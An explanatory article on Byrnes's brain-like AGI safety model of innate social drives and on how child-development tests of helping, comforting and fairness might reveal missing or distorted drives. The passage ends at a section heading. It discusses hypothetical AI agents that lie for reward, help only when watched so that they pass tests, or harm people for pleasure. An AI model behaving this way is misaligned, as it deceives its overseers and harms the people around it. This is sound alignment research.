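# Developmental and clinical tests for missing or distorted social drives in brain-like AGI

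## Brain-like AGI, innate social drives and the faults a test would look for

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical form of artificial general intelligence (software that could do most of the thinking a person can do) that would learn and form motives by the same principles as the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has worked on the idea for years. His first long treatment of it was *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). One safety approach he has explored is to give such a system copies of the innate drives behind human compassion and norm-following.

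Such a copy would probably have gaps. Psychologists already test helping, comforting and fairness in children, and measure empathy and psychopathy in patients and offenders. Similar tests might expose the gaps while a machine is still in training, though the machine might learn to pass them despite the gaps. A tester first needs some idea of what a social drive is and how a copy of one could go wrong.

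### Two subsystems

Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch. The Learning Subsystem (the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, more than nine tenths of the brain) starts life nearly blank, like a randomly initialized neural network, and builds a model of the world from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, learns very little. Its genetically specified circuits send reward signals that mark pain as bad, eating when hungry as good, and perhaps dozens of other things as good or bad.

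A close equivalent in AI is the reward function, the code in reinforcement learning that scores what happens to a program as it learns by trial and reward. The builders of a brain-like AGI would have to write that code. Byrnes, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), considers it the most important place to intervene. He expects that an agent without social drives in its reward function would pursue reward with complete indifference to people and lie whenever lying increased its reward.

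Byrnes distinguishes innate drives, rewards and desires, which people mix up in everyday speech. An innate drive is a circuit, and a reward is the signal that the circuit emits. Eating cheese causes reward in a mouse, but the cheese itself is not a reward. A desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and has come to seem good in itself. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) gives world peace and a nap as examples. An innate social drive is therefore a part of the reward function that responds to other people's states or attitudes and is built in before the agent learns any values. When an agent says what it wants, it is at best reporting its desires, which are several steps of learning away from its drives.

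Values come from innate drives and life experience together. A wolf or chimpanzee brought up in a loving human family does not turn out like a human child, because it lacks the drives that the upbringing would have worked on. But societies whose members presumably had much the same drives have held opposite views about slavery.

This theory is one researcher's synthesis, and parts of it are contested. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who finds it promising, reviewed the evidence for it in the magazine Asterisk. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if those regions hold many purpose-built circuits. Catherine Dulac's laboratory has identified a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and drives the animal to seek company. These findings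 support the general division of labour but provide much less evidence about any particular human social circuit. Marblestone describes the theory as "far from validated in its details".

Many evolutionary psychologists also think that the genome specifies far more of the mind's content than Byrnes allows. The relevance of his model is disputed too. Byrnes expects that large language models will not become true general intelligence and that developers will converge on a brain-like design. If he is wrong about that, his model has little bearing on the systems people will build.

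### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes uses the term "Sympathy Reward" for the reward people get from believing that someone they regard as a friend feels good, and the penalty they get from believing that the friend feels bad. For example, when a friend calls from another city to say that her father is in hospital, the listener feels worse and wants to do something about it, even though nothing in the listener's room has changed.

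Approval Reward is the same reward when the other person's feeling is about oneself. For example, if someone important makes a confusing remark and one realises an hour later that it was a compliment, the pleasure comes at the moment of realising. *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes's companion piece, traces much of human life to this reward. People find that they can get a faint version of it just by imagining how they look to those they admire, and Byrnes guesses that some do this 10,000 times a day. Pride, self-image and some reluctance to break norms in private grow out of this habit.

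Both rewards have reversed versions for enemies: pleasure at an enemy's suffering (Schadenfreude Reward) and an urge to pick fights (Provocation Reward). Byrnes would like to leave these out of an AGI.

Byrnes wants both of the friendly drives, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, because each restrains the other. An agent with only a strong Sympathy Reward might decide that the kindest thing to do is strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Approval Reward discourages this, since people object to it. Approval Reward alone is no safer, because an agent can win approval through flattery and lies. So a tester would care about the proportion between the two as well as their presence, but Byrnes says he does not know what it should be.

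### How a fixed circuit can respond to a sad friend

Concepts such as "my friend" or "sad" form in the cortex during life, in patterns of cells that the genome cannot specify in advance, and the hypothalamus contains nothing that stands for them. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2022) gives the example of an acquaintance called Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks the listener is stupid. Understanding the insult takes grammar, some politics and a knowledge of Rita, all of it learned, but the sting comes from an innate circuit. Something has to connect the learned concepts to that circuit, which is a case of what cognitive scientists call the symbol grounding problem.

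Saying that learning makes the connection doesn't solve the puzzle, because learning needs a signal that marks when a guess was right, and the puzzle is where that signal comes from. Byrnes concedes that a sceptic could take this as a reason to abandon the idea of a nearly blank Learning Subsystem.

His own solution, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), runs roughly as follows.

1. Crude innate detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and eye contact. When one fires, it switches on a signal that amounts to "thinking of another person".
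2. Small learning circuits, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors or short-term predictors, learn which patterns in the cortex go with which signals in the Steering Subsystem. One learns the patterns that accompany one's own displeasure. Another learns the patterns that accompany the person signal, so that the mere thought of an absent friend can switch it on.
3. While the person signal is on, attention to one's own bodily sensations drops for a fraction of a second. Any concept of a feeling that is active at that instant therefore belongs to the other person, and the predictor that learned from one's own displeasure now fires for hers.
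4. The Steering Subsystem receives the person signal and the displeasure signal together. It needs no concept of sadness to act on the combination. A friend-or-enemy setting fixes whether the result is a penalty or a reward, and bodily arousal, which tracks how much the encounter matters, scales it up or down.

As a rough formula, reward = *a* × *f* × *p*, where *p* is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and *a* is arousal. With made-up numbers, a close friend in pain (*a* = 2, *f* = 1, *p* = −1) gives a reward of −2. The same pain in a person who causes little arousal (*a* = 0.1, *f* = 1) gives −0.1, and in an enemy who causes as much arousal as the close friend (*a* = 2, *f* = −1) it gives +2. The formula simplifies Byrnes's account. He suspects that "friend" and "enemy" are two groups of cells that inhibit each other and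 have partly different effects, and that very high arousal can feel bad by itself.

Approval Reward needs no additional mechanism. The detectors fire most strongly when another person turns and makes eye contact, and at that moment the other person is usually thinking about whoever they are looking at.

Byrnes is sure of the detectors and the predictors, fairly comfortable with the shift of attention, and openly speculative about the final circuit. As far as he knows, nobody has found the friend and enemy cells. Behavioural evidence does not settle much either. The University of Southern California's Dornsife college reports a study in which people came to care more about someone whose joy had brought them rewards, and went on caring after the rewards stopped. On Byrnes's model, the rewards could have moved that person towards "friend", and an innate circuit then produced the caring. The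 result could equally mean that people learn sympathy itself by association, which would leave less of an innate drive to copy.

### Why a copy would be incomplete

Knowledge of the biology is incomplete, and the human hypothalamus contains many small groups of cells that nobody has studied. Byrnes thinks researchers can realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry responsible for 80% of human social intuitions and behaviour. Those figures are a rule of thumb, not an estimate from data, and they don't specify what the other 80% of the circuitry does.

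Byrnes thinks that separate circuits underlie play, loneliness, love and a general drive to think about other people. If an agent lacked that last drive, even a perfect copy of the sympathy circuit might hardly ever fire, because the agent would seldom think about people.

Installing what is known would also be difficult. The reward function has to pick out the agent's concepts of human emotions, and a full working model of those emotions would help engineers design it to do so. Byrnes says that no such model exists and that he does not know how to get one soon.

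Designers would also change the drives on purpose, to leave out unwanted ones such as jealousy and bloodlust. But this may also remove traits they want to keep. A sense of fairness might develop from the same reactions as jealousy, so that an agent without jealousy would not care about fairness. And if the agent recognises feelings in others using predictors that learned from its own feelings, removing an emotion could leave it unable to respond to that emotion in people. Byrnes reluctantly suspects that spite may have to stay at a very low level, or at least be present for part of training.

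An AGI is also unlikely to grow up with a human body, in a human community or at human speed, so even a faithful copy of human social drives could lead it to behave differently from people. If it fell within the human range in every respect, researchers could predict its conduct by looking at people. Since it will not, they would need a theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and nobody has written one. Tests are attractive partly as a substitute for that theory, though Byrnes doubts that they would be enough by themselves.

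### Five faults

A missing drive is absent or too weak to affect behaviour. A distorted drive is present but has the wrong sign, strength or target. The five faults in the table are inferred from Byrnes's model by asking what would happen if each part of it failed. Byrnes discusses the last two himself. All five are hypothetical in an AGI.

Suppose an agent is sorting parts in a workshop when a woman at the next bench traps her hand in a drawer and cries out.

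| Fault | What has failed | What the agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Drive absent | Her distress produces no penalty | It carries on sorting, and helps only if she asks |
| Drive too weak | The penalty is so small that most other rewards outweigh it | It helps when idle, but finishes the batch first if a bonus depends on it |
| Wrong sign | Her distress produces reward | It watches, and later sets the drawer to jam again |
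| Wrong target | The agent misjudges who counts as a person | It ignores her because a welding mask hides her face, or rushes to rescue a doll |
| Approval-seeking without sympathy | Approval Reward works and Sympathy Reward does not | It hurries over if the foreman is watching, and otherwise keeps sorting |

The wrong sign looks like the easiest fault to prevent, since a programmer could permanently fix the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". The risk returns if the design has to keep some spite.

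Errors of target are harder to engineer away because who or what a person sympathizes with can change. Byrnes writes that people can fail to sympathize with someone who is suffering because they don't pay attention to her, see her as an automaton, an enemy or unimportant, or believe she is fine. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, so even a person with a working drive has a motive to avoid sympathizing in one of these ways. People can also sympathize with the wrong target, and Byrnes gives the example of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA.

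Approval-seeking without sympathy should worry a tester most, because somebody is usually watching during a test. Byrnes thinks an agent would learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. Seeming honest immediately affects how people react, and every episode of approval involves a person expressing approval, while only some involve the agent telling the truth. One reader's reply to *Social drives 2* describes a strong need to be liked alongside almost no concern for others, which is a faint human parallel. It is a single self-report from someone who also has trouble identifying her own emotions, and Byrnes's first guess was that she did feel concern but did not notice it.

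A real copy might well have several of these faults at once. Byrnes derives the sympathy and approval rewards from one circuit, so a fault in a shared part should damage both. If arousal is too low, both weaken, which is how he explains one kind of psychopathy. If the person detectors fail to register someone, the agent won't care how she feels or what she thinks of it. An agent that fails a comforting task should therefore also be unusually indifferent to praise, and a tester could check for both.

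The prediction depends on a single circuit producing both rewards, and Byrnes admits that there could just as well have been two, three or seven. Even with one circuit, experience can make one reward stronger than the other. Somebody who reacts weakly to people in the distance but strongly to eye contact will end up caring more about being liked than about others being well. An AGI's training material could have a similar effect. Byrnes points out that watching videos of people could give an AGI Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, which requires live people who react to it. An AGI that learned mostly from users grading its answers might instead seek approval more than it sympathizes with people.

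### Drive, knowledge, capacity and behaviour

In the workshop, the drive is whatever makes the woman's pain affect the agent's reward. The agent has the knowledge if its model of the world includes the fact that she is hurt, and the capacity if it can free her hand when somebody asks or pays it to. Its propensity is what it does unprompted. A test observes only its behaviour, which is what it does on that particular occasion.

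An agent that does nothing when someone cries out in pain may lack the drive to help. It may also have missed the cry, be unable to help, or find the person's pain so unpleasant that it turns away. People allow for this when they judge one another. In Byrnes's example, Alice's failure to help Bob when he is suffering is good evidence about her sympathy if she is talking to him at the time, but almost no evidence if she is abroad or has not heard about it. A useful test would have to make sure that the agent knows help is needed and is able to give it, and would probably have to give the agent something to lose by helping.

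Success is just as ambiguous. The indifferent agent that Byrnes expects by default could understand suffering very well, since understanding people is useful for almost any goal. Asking it what the woman feels would test its knowledge, and asking it to help would test its ability to do so. If it helped unprompted, the cause could be sympathy, a wish for credit, or a calculation that injured staff slow down the sorting. A false pass is a normal result from an agent whose drive is missing or distorted.

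Programmers could log a machine's reward signal, which they could not do with a child, and see whether a penalty arrives when someone cries out. They would still not know whether the learned predictor behind that penalty responds to distress or to something that usually accompanies it, such as a raised voice.

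## Helping, comforting and fairness tasks with young children

Toddlers pose a similar problem because they cannot explain why they help. Developmental psychologists therefore stage two similar-looking versions of an event, only one of which leaves an adult needing help. If children step in only when there is a need, they are not simply reacting to the sight of an object on the floor, such as a marker. The method is less good at showing why the need matters to them, which is the subject of most disputes over these tasks.

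### Helping with a dropped marker

In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 children aged 18 months. Each child watched a man they had just met run into ten difficulties of four kinds. Each difficulty had a matching control.

| Task | The man's problem | The control |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | He drops a marker by accident and cannot reach it | He throws the marker on the floor on purpose |
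| Cabinet | He wants to put magazines in a cabinet and bumps into its closed doors | He bumps into the doors while trying to lift the magazines on top |
| Book | A book slips off as he tries to add it to a stack | He places the book beside the stack |
| Flap | A spoon falls through a small hole in a box, and he does not know that the box has a flap at the side | He throws the spoon into the box on purpose |

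For the first ten seconds the man looked only at the object. He then looked back and forth between the object and the child, and after twenty seconds he named his problem aloud. He never thanked or rewarded the children. Each child did five of the tasks in a version where the man needed help and the other five in a control version where he did not, so each task compares 12 children with 12 others.

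In six of the ten tasks, children performed the helpful act significantly more often when the man needed it. Of the 24 children, 22 helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average to help, and 84% of the helpful acts came in the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at the child or mentioned his problem.

The other four tasks, which involved clips, a cap, a chair and a tool, produced no reliable difference. A toddler who readily hands over a marker may not understand what an adult is trying to do with a tool.

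Three young chimpanzees raised by people had more of the same trouble. They fetched out-of-reach objects for a familiar caretaker 5, 10 and 9 times when she was trying to get them, and 0, 3 and 0 times in the controls. But they did not reliably help with obstacles, failed results or mistaken methods, even after the experimenters added two tasks with a more obvious problem and allowed more time. Warneken and Tomasello think the chimpanzees were willing to help but could not tell what was needed. If the experimenters had used only cabinets and books, the chimpanzees would have seemed to have no wish to help, and someone testing a machine could make the same mistake.

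People had previously rewarded the three chimpanzees for handing over objects they were already holding, though not for fetching objects that were out of reach. With so few animals, nobody can say how much of the fetching came from that earlier training. An AGI would have a far longer history of reward, and a tester would have to know what it had been rewarded for.

### Payment and praise

Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, examined how rewards affect helping. An experimenter sat at a desk and kept dropping things. When a child picked one up for her, her response depended on the child's group. She gave some children a cube that worked an attractive jingling machine ("For this, you get a cube"), thanked and praised others, and took the object from the rest and carried on without a word.

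Once a child had helped five times, the test began, with nine more chances to help but no cubes or praise. The experimenters put a light-up musical toy in the opposite corner, so a child usually had to leave it to help. Each group had 12 children. Those who had earlier received no response helped on 89% of trials, those who had received praise on 81%, and those who had received cubes on 53%.

Warneken and Tomasello see this as an overjustification effect, in which an external reward displaces an existing motive. They argue that the effect could not occur unless toddlers already wanted to help.

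The drop alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because a learner that helped only for cubes would also help less once the cubes stopped (extinction). The group that received no response is more informative. Those children had already helped five times without being thanked, and they kept leaving an attractive toy to help an adult who gave them nothing. It is hard to see what was rewarding this behaviour other than the helping itself. However, a parent sat silently in the room throughout, so the children still had an audience.

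The 89% also covers only children who had already helped the five times that the procedure required. Of the 54 children who began the experiment, 36 reached the test. Of the rest, eight would not leave their parent, five moved freely around the room but never helped, and five helped between one and four times.

Rewards had a similar effect on sharing. In *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016) gave 96 three-year-olds chances to even out an unfair division by giving up some of what they had. They did this in three situations: after children worked together, after a windfall, and when one child decided how to divide things. In all three, children who had earlier received a reward for sharing equally were less willing to share than those who had received praise or nothing. If a brain-like AGI responded similarly, developers who rewarded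 it for kindness during training could weaken the behaviour they later tested for.

### Why toddlers help

Warneken and Tomasello offer a strong interpretation in a later paper, *The roots of human altruism* (2009), which describes infants as "naturally altruistic" and very likely unconcerned with reputation or with getting something back. On this view, upbringing shapes a tendency that children already have.

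Others think much of this early behaviour is not altruism. In a 2014 review of the possible motives, the developmental psychologist Markus Paulus pointed out that a toddler might enjoy the social exchange, or might adopt the adult's goal and want the marker back on the desk without caring about the man. Jeremy Carpendale and colleagues, in *On the Nature of Toddlers' Helping* (2015), suggest that toddlers are interested in what adults do and want to join in.

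The controls show that children do not pick up markers indiscriminately, but they do not fully exclude these accounts. A child who wanted only company could also pick up the marker more often when a man is straining towards it than when he has thrown it away, because only the straining man gives the child something to join in with.

Most children acted before the man had looked at them, which counts against a simple version of the interaction account. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) also cites evidence from Warneken that children aged 25 and 28 months fix a problem for an adult who is facing away and has not yet noticed it. A child who wanted to play with the adult would have more reason to wait until she turned round. Unlike preschoolers and adults, toddlers also help whether or not an observer is present and whether or not the recipient thanks them. Measurements of children's pupils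 as they watch a person in need are also relevant to this dispute.

Parental encouragement could also explain where the motive to help came from. Warneken and Tomasello reply that children of 18 months are too young to have received much verbal encouragement, and that both the tasks and the man were new to them. Audun Dahl, who has observed infants at home with their families, found that parents do encourage and thank them for helping in the second year. In *Explicit Scaffolding Increases Simple Helping in Younger Infants* (2017), Dahl and colleagues encouraged and praised half of a group of infants aged 13 to 18 months during simple helping tasks. Among those under 15 months, the encouraged infants helped about twice as often as the others, and they continued to help more for several trials after the encouragement stopped. Encouragement made no difference to the older infants.

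This result could mean that adults create the motive, or that infants already care and adults only teach them what to do. The absence of any effect after 15 months slightly favors the second explanation, but the older infants had also received several more months of encouragement at home.

The dispute affects how to interpret each result. A machine that enjoyed company but had no Sympathy Reward could pass the marker task, because Byrnes's model includes separate drives for things like play. If helping needs encouragement to get started, a machine with a good copy of the human drives could fail because nobody had shown it how to help.

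### Comforting someone who is hurt

A dropped marker causes little distress, so researchers use a simulated injury to see how children react to suffering. The mother or an experimenter pretends to bump her knee or catch her finger in a clipboard, winces and moans briefly, and then recovers, without asking the child for anything. In a study of helping at 14 months, Warneken and Tomasello note that children as young as 12 months show concern for people in distress and sometimes comfort them.

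Coders then watch a video of the child and score several reactions separately.

- *Concern* is a worried face, a softened voice or a gesture directed at the injured person. Coders usually score acts of comfort, such as patting her or bringing her a toy, on their own scale.
- *Inquiry* is an effort to work out what happened, for example by looking back and forth between the finger and the clipboard.
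- *Self-distress* is whimpering, crying or seeking comfort for oneself.
- *Indifference* is carrying on as before, or glancing up and turning away.

The separate scores are useful because they distinguish a child who bursts into tears from one who pats her mother's hand. Both react strongly, but only the second does anything for her mother.

*Development of Concern for Others* (Zahn-Waxler et al., 1992) followed a small group of children through the second year of life. The researchers staged injuries and trained the mothers to describe real incidents at home, both those the child had caused and those the child only saw. During that year, the children began to help, share and comfort, and they did so more often and in more ways as they grew older. Some also showed signs of concern and tried to understand what was wrong. The home reports make it less likely that the children were reacting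 to unconvincing acting, though mothers are not neutral observers of their own children.

*Caring Babies* (2021), by Maayan Davidov and colleagues, reports on 165 infants seen at 3, 6, 12 and 18 months. The infants showed modest signs of concern for others within the first half-year, and self-distress was uncommon. These results count against an influential theory that babies in the first year cannot tell another person's distress from their own. On that theory, babies first catch the emotion, much as newborns in a nursery cry when one of them starts, and concern develops later from this contagion, so the youngest babies should have been the most upset. Davidov, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues had already disputed the theory in a 2013 review.

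The evidence at three months depends heavily on how coders read a baby's face. A furrowed brow could mean concern, concentration, or wariness of a mother who has suddenly started moaning. The evidence at later ages is more convincing because an 18-month-old can do something to help the injured person.

Indifference is also hard to interpret. When an adult pretends to hurt a finger, a shy child may freeze, and an alert one may notice that the finger is fine. With an AGI, there is the further problem that the scale for concern depends mostly on face and voice. Engineers would decide what an AGI's face and voice did, if it had them, so only its attention and actions would be left to score.

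### A victim who shows no emotion

Even a comforting pat might be a child's way of stopping an unpleasant noise. Amrisha Vaish, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello (2009) addressed this possibility in *Sympathy Through Affective Perspective Taking and Its Relation to Prosocial Behavior in Toddlers*. Children of 18 and 25 months watched one adult destroy or take away another adult's belongings. In the control condition, the first adult did something similar that harmed nobody. The second adult kept a neutral expression in both conditions.

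The children looked more concerned when the victim was harmed, and they later helped her more. Those who looked more concerned during the event also tended to help more afterwards.

The victim did not cry, frown or raise her voice, so the children could not have caught her distress from these cues by emotional contagion. They had to infer from the event itself that it was bad for her. In Byrnes's model, the learned predictors handle this step.

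The experiment does not show where the concern comes from. An 18-month-old may have seen enough broken toys to expect tears when something breaks, and may be reacting to those expected tears, though some would still call that sympathy. The child might instead dislike what the aggressor did and feel little for the victim, but this is less likely because concerned looks were linked to later kindness toward the victim.

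A similar test would help with the problem of the raised voice. If a machine's reward signal drops both when someone cries out and when someone silently reads a letter the machine knows contains bad news, the predictor behind the penalty is responding to more than sound. If the signal drops only for the cry, the machine has something closer to a dislike of noise.

### Three ways to divide sweets

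In fairness tasks, being fair also means giving something up. In *Egalitarianism in young children*, Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach (2008) had 229 Swiss children aged 3 to 8 divide sweets with an anonymous partner. Each child made one choice in each of three games. In the pairs of numbers below, the child's sweets come first and the partner's second.

- In the *prosocial game* the choice was (1,1) or (1,0).
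- In the *envy game* it was (1,1) or (1,2).
- In the *sharing game* it was (1,1) or (2,0).

The experimenters used a photograph to show whether the partner's group was from the child's own playschool, kindergarten or school, or from a different one. They told the children that no other child, parent or teacher would learn what they chose. Before each game they checked that the child understood it, and they excluded three children who did not. The first two games used chance as the control, because a child who cares only about her own sweets has no reason to prefer either option. A group of such children would choose (1,1) about half the time.

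The games separate motives that a single game would mix up. A formula from Fehr and the economist Klaus Schmidt (1999) helps to show how. If a child receives *x* sweets and her partner receives *y*, the division is worth

*x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

to her. Here α is how much she minds having less than her partner, and β is how much she minds having more. An equal division of (1,1) is always worth 1.

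In the prosocial game, (1,0) is worth 1 − β, so the child chooses equality if she dislikes having more at all (β above 0). In the envy game, (1,2) is worth 1 − α, so she chooses equality if she dislikes having less at all (α above 0). In the sharing game, (2,0) is worth 2 − 2β, so she gives up a sweet only if β is greater than ½.

Minding having less and minding having more are therefore different motives, although both lead to equal shares. Minding having less protects the child's own position and requires no goodwill, since envy or anger at a slight would produce it. Minding having more works against her interests, so it is better evidence that she cares about her partner or about a rule. A spiteful child, who likes her partner to have less, has a positive α and a negative β. She makes the same choice as a fair child in the envy game. Their choices differ only in the prosocial game, where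 the spiteful child chooses (1,0).

In the sharing game, only 2 of 23 children aged 3 to 4 (8.7%) shared with a partner from their own group, compared with 22% at ages 5 to 6 and 45% at ages 7 to 8. In the two games where sharing did not reduce the child's own reward, the younger children's choices did not differ reliably from chance, while 78% of the oldest chose equality in the prosocial game and 80% in the envy game. Fehr and colleagues also classified the children with own-group partners by their choices across all three games.

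| Type | Prosocial | Envy | Sharing | Ages 3–4 | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly egalitarian | (1,1) | (1,1) | (1,1) | 4% | 14% | 30% |
| Weakly egalitarian | (1,1) | (1,1) | (2,0) | 17% | 19% | 30% |
| Strongly generous | (1,1) | (1,2) | (1,1) | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| Weakly generous | (1,1) | (1,2) | (2,0) | 39% | 22% | 11% |
| Spiteful | (1,0) | (1,1) | (2,0) | 22% | 22% | 14% |

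The remaining children fit none of the types.

As children get older, they choose generous splits less often and equal splits more often. An agent whose main social drive is Sympathy Reward would find its partner's extra sweet rewarding, so in the envy game it would choose (1,2), one sweet for itself and two for its partner. Most seven-year-olds do not make that choice. The agent would look odd compared with healthy schoolchildren, though few people would call its choice a fault.

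Some children in the spiteful row may have been indifferent to their partner's sweets. A child who wanted only her own sweets would always take (2,0) in the sharing game and pick at random in the other two, so she would match the spiteful pattern by chance one time in four. The 22% at ages 3 to 4 is close to that rate and amounts to five children, so chance could account for some or all of them. A single round of the games cannot distinguish a missing drive from a reversed one, but repeated rounds could. An indifferent agent would choose (1,0) in ten prosocial games in a row about once in a thousand attempts, provided the tester kept changing the side on which each option appeared.

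There are other explanations for the change with age. Fehr and colleagues mention that children may learn at school that teachers approve of equality. Older children may also be more sensitive to what others think of them, even others who cannot identify them. Steinbeis and Singer (2013) had children play the same three games and found that older children were less likely to give a partner the minimum. Part of this change was associated with weaker feelings about doing better or worse than someone else. On that account, some of the improvement comes from an unpleasant motive fading, so a tester would see the same choices even if sympathy had not grown.

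### Refusing an unfair offer

Unlike the games above, another task lets a child destroy sweets. Two children sit facing each other at an apparatus that holds sweets for both. One child, the actor, can pull a green handle, which delivers the sweets as they are, or a red handle, which tips them all into a bowl so that nobody gets any. On some trials the split favours the other child, for instance one sweet for the actor and four for the other child. In another version it favours the actor by the same amount. On control trials the split is equal, which shows whether a child simply likes pulling the red handle.

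Children show disadvantageous inequity aversion when they refuse one sweet because another child would get four, and advantageous inequity aversion when they refuse four because the other child would get only one. Peter Blake and Katherine McAuliffe found that young children in the Boston area readily refused to have less, and that by about age eight children also refused to have more, a sacrifice that somewhat surprised Blake.

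The formula explains his surprise. Accepting four sweets while the other child gets one is worth 4 − 3β, and refusing is worth 0, so a child should refuse only if β is above 4/3. Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that β would be less than 1, because they thought it implausible that anyone would throw away a dollar just to be less far ahead. So a child who refuses probably has some further motive, perhaps following a rule or wanting to look fair to the child opposite. In Byrnes's terms, Approval Reward could account for the refusal without any sympathy. The Swiss games are a better test of sympathy because the partners were anonymous.

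In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) used a standard version of this task with 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. By middle childhood, children in all seven populations refused to accept less than a peer. Children in only three populations came to refuse more than a peer, and they did so at later ages. Boston University's article about the research, *It's Not Fair!*, names Canada, the United States and Uganda as the places where children were surprisingly alike.

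This difference would be hard to explain if a single drive for fairness caused both refusals. Children nearly everywhere seem to develop a dislike of getting a smaller share, while disliking a larger one seems to depend more on what their community teaches. However, the study cannot separate the effect of teaching from the many other differences among the seven populations.

This matters for the plan to leave jealousy out of an AGI, which would amount to lowering α. Studies of children cannot show whether a dislike of having more than others would still develop without jealousy, because children have the capacity for both.

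### Preferring helpers

The helping and fairness tasks require a child who can move about or follow instructions. In *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom tested whether babies already judge how others behave. Infants of 6 and 10 months watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below, and another pushed it down from above. An experimenter then offered the baby both characters to reach for.

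Fourteen of the 16 older infants and all 12 younger ones reached for the helper. In a control, the same characters pushed an object that had no eyes and did not move by itself, and the infants showed no preference. This suggested that they cared about the helping and did not just like upward movement.

The result became famous, but later attempts to repeat it had mixed success. Damian Scarf and colleagues (2012) argued that the babies might have been responding to simpler features of the display, such as the climber's bounce at the top of the hill after the helper's push. When the researchers moved the bounce to the bottom, infants preferred the hinderer.

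ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run the same experiment together, then carried out a much larger test. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports on 567 infants aged between about 5½ and 10½ months, from 37 laboratories. About 49% chose the helper. In the control with a lifeless object, about 56% chose the character that pushed it upwards. Neither figure differed reliably from chance, and the two did not differ reliably from each other. These results are from the original version of the paper, for which the journal issued a correction in 2025. The paper concludes that infants' preference for helpers in this task is weaker than earlier studies estimated, develops later, or does not exist.

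In the 2007 study, 26 of 28 infants (93%) preferred the helper, a much larger share than in the replication. The replication used filmed displays and a standard procedure across many sites, and some researchers may suspect that films hold infants' attention less well than live puppets. But a preference as strong as the original one should have at least partly survived the change in method. The result applies only to the hill task, and other experiments on early social judgement use different scenes.

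This task should not serve as a standard for machines. A test needs a normal result that an agent missing the drive would not produce. If healthy infants choose the helper about half the time, an agent that picks at random will match them. Even if the original finding had held up, reaching for a helpful puppet shows a judgement about others. An agent could prefer helpers because they are useful and still feel nothing when someone gets hurt.

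### Matching the tasks to the five faults

Each of the other tasks could expose some of the faults that Byrnes's model suggests. The matches in the table are inferences from the tasks' design.

| Fault | Results that would point to it | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Drive absent | No unrequested help; indifference to an injury; random choices in the prosocial game | A learned rule to help and divide equally |
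| Drive too weak | Help that stops when an attractive toy is available; equality when it is free, but (2,0) in the sharing game | Tasks in which helping costs nothing |
| Wrong sign | Pleasure at an injury; a steady choice of (1,0) | The envy game, where spite and fairness produce the same choice |
| Wrong target | Concern for an adult who moans but none for a calm victim; sharing with one group only | Testing with a single familiar, expressive adult |
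| Approval-seeking without sympathy | Help that fades when the adult never reacts, or that is missing when she faces away | Praise, or a parent in the room |

No row depends on just one task. To test for approval-seeking, for example, someone could use the silent experimenter from the 2008 reward study, add an adult who faces away, and finish with the anonymous sharing game. An agent would fit this fault well if it helped only when the adult might react and kept both sweets when nobody would find out, and even better if it passed the same tasks when people praised it. But older children and adults also behave better when someone is watching, so the size of the difference would matter more than whether there is one.

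### How much healthy children vary

Healthy children fail these tasks quite often. In the 2008 study, five of the 46 toddlers who left their parent's side never helped. A rule that treated any agent that never helped as faulty would therefore flag about one ordinary toddler in nine. Some of those five may have been tired or wary of a stranger. Finding out whether such children grow up to be less caring would take years of follow-up.

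Children vary more in the sharing game. Fewer than half of the Swiss children aged 7 to 8 gave up a sweet for a partner from their own school, so a machine that always kept both sweets would be acting as most of them did. Fehr and colleagues also found that children without siblings were 28% more likely to share than children with siblings. Among those with siblings, the youngest were 17% less willing to share than children who had younger brothers or sisters.

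Group membership had a larger effect. At ages 7 to 8, 45% shared with a partner from their own school but only 12% with one from another school. The gap widened with age as sharing within the group increased. In the envy game, boys treated the two groups differently and girls hardly did. A tester who counted every preference for one's own group as an error of target would find that error in most of the older sharers. An AGI might well need to meet a stricter standard than these Swiss children do, but that standard would have to come from something other than the comparison with children.

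The design of the experiments limits what we can infer about any one child. In the 2006 helping study, no child did the same task both when help was needed and when it wasn't, so the evidence for helping comes from comparing groups of 12. Each child's score comes from a few trials on a single day. A machine could repeat both versions many times, which would make its score much more precise, but the children's norms would still be rough.

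Culture further complicates the choice of norms. In four of the seven societies that Blake and colleagues visited, children did not reliably refuse a larger share than their partner's at any age studied, and there is no reason to think that all these children lacked a social drive. Designers who want an AGI to turn down an unfair advantage are choosing a norm that some communities teach, and an agent that accepts the four sweets may simply not have learned it.

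## Psychopathy checklists and empathy questionnaires

A helping or fairness task samples a few minutes of a child's behaviour. Clinicians who assess patients and offenders mostly use ratings, in which someone who has studied a person's records, or lived with them, judges how well a list of descriptions fits. Ratings can cover years of behaviour outside a test, but they depend on what the rater saw and, in court, on which side is paying the rater.

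### Four instruments

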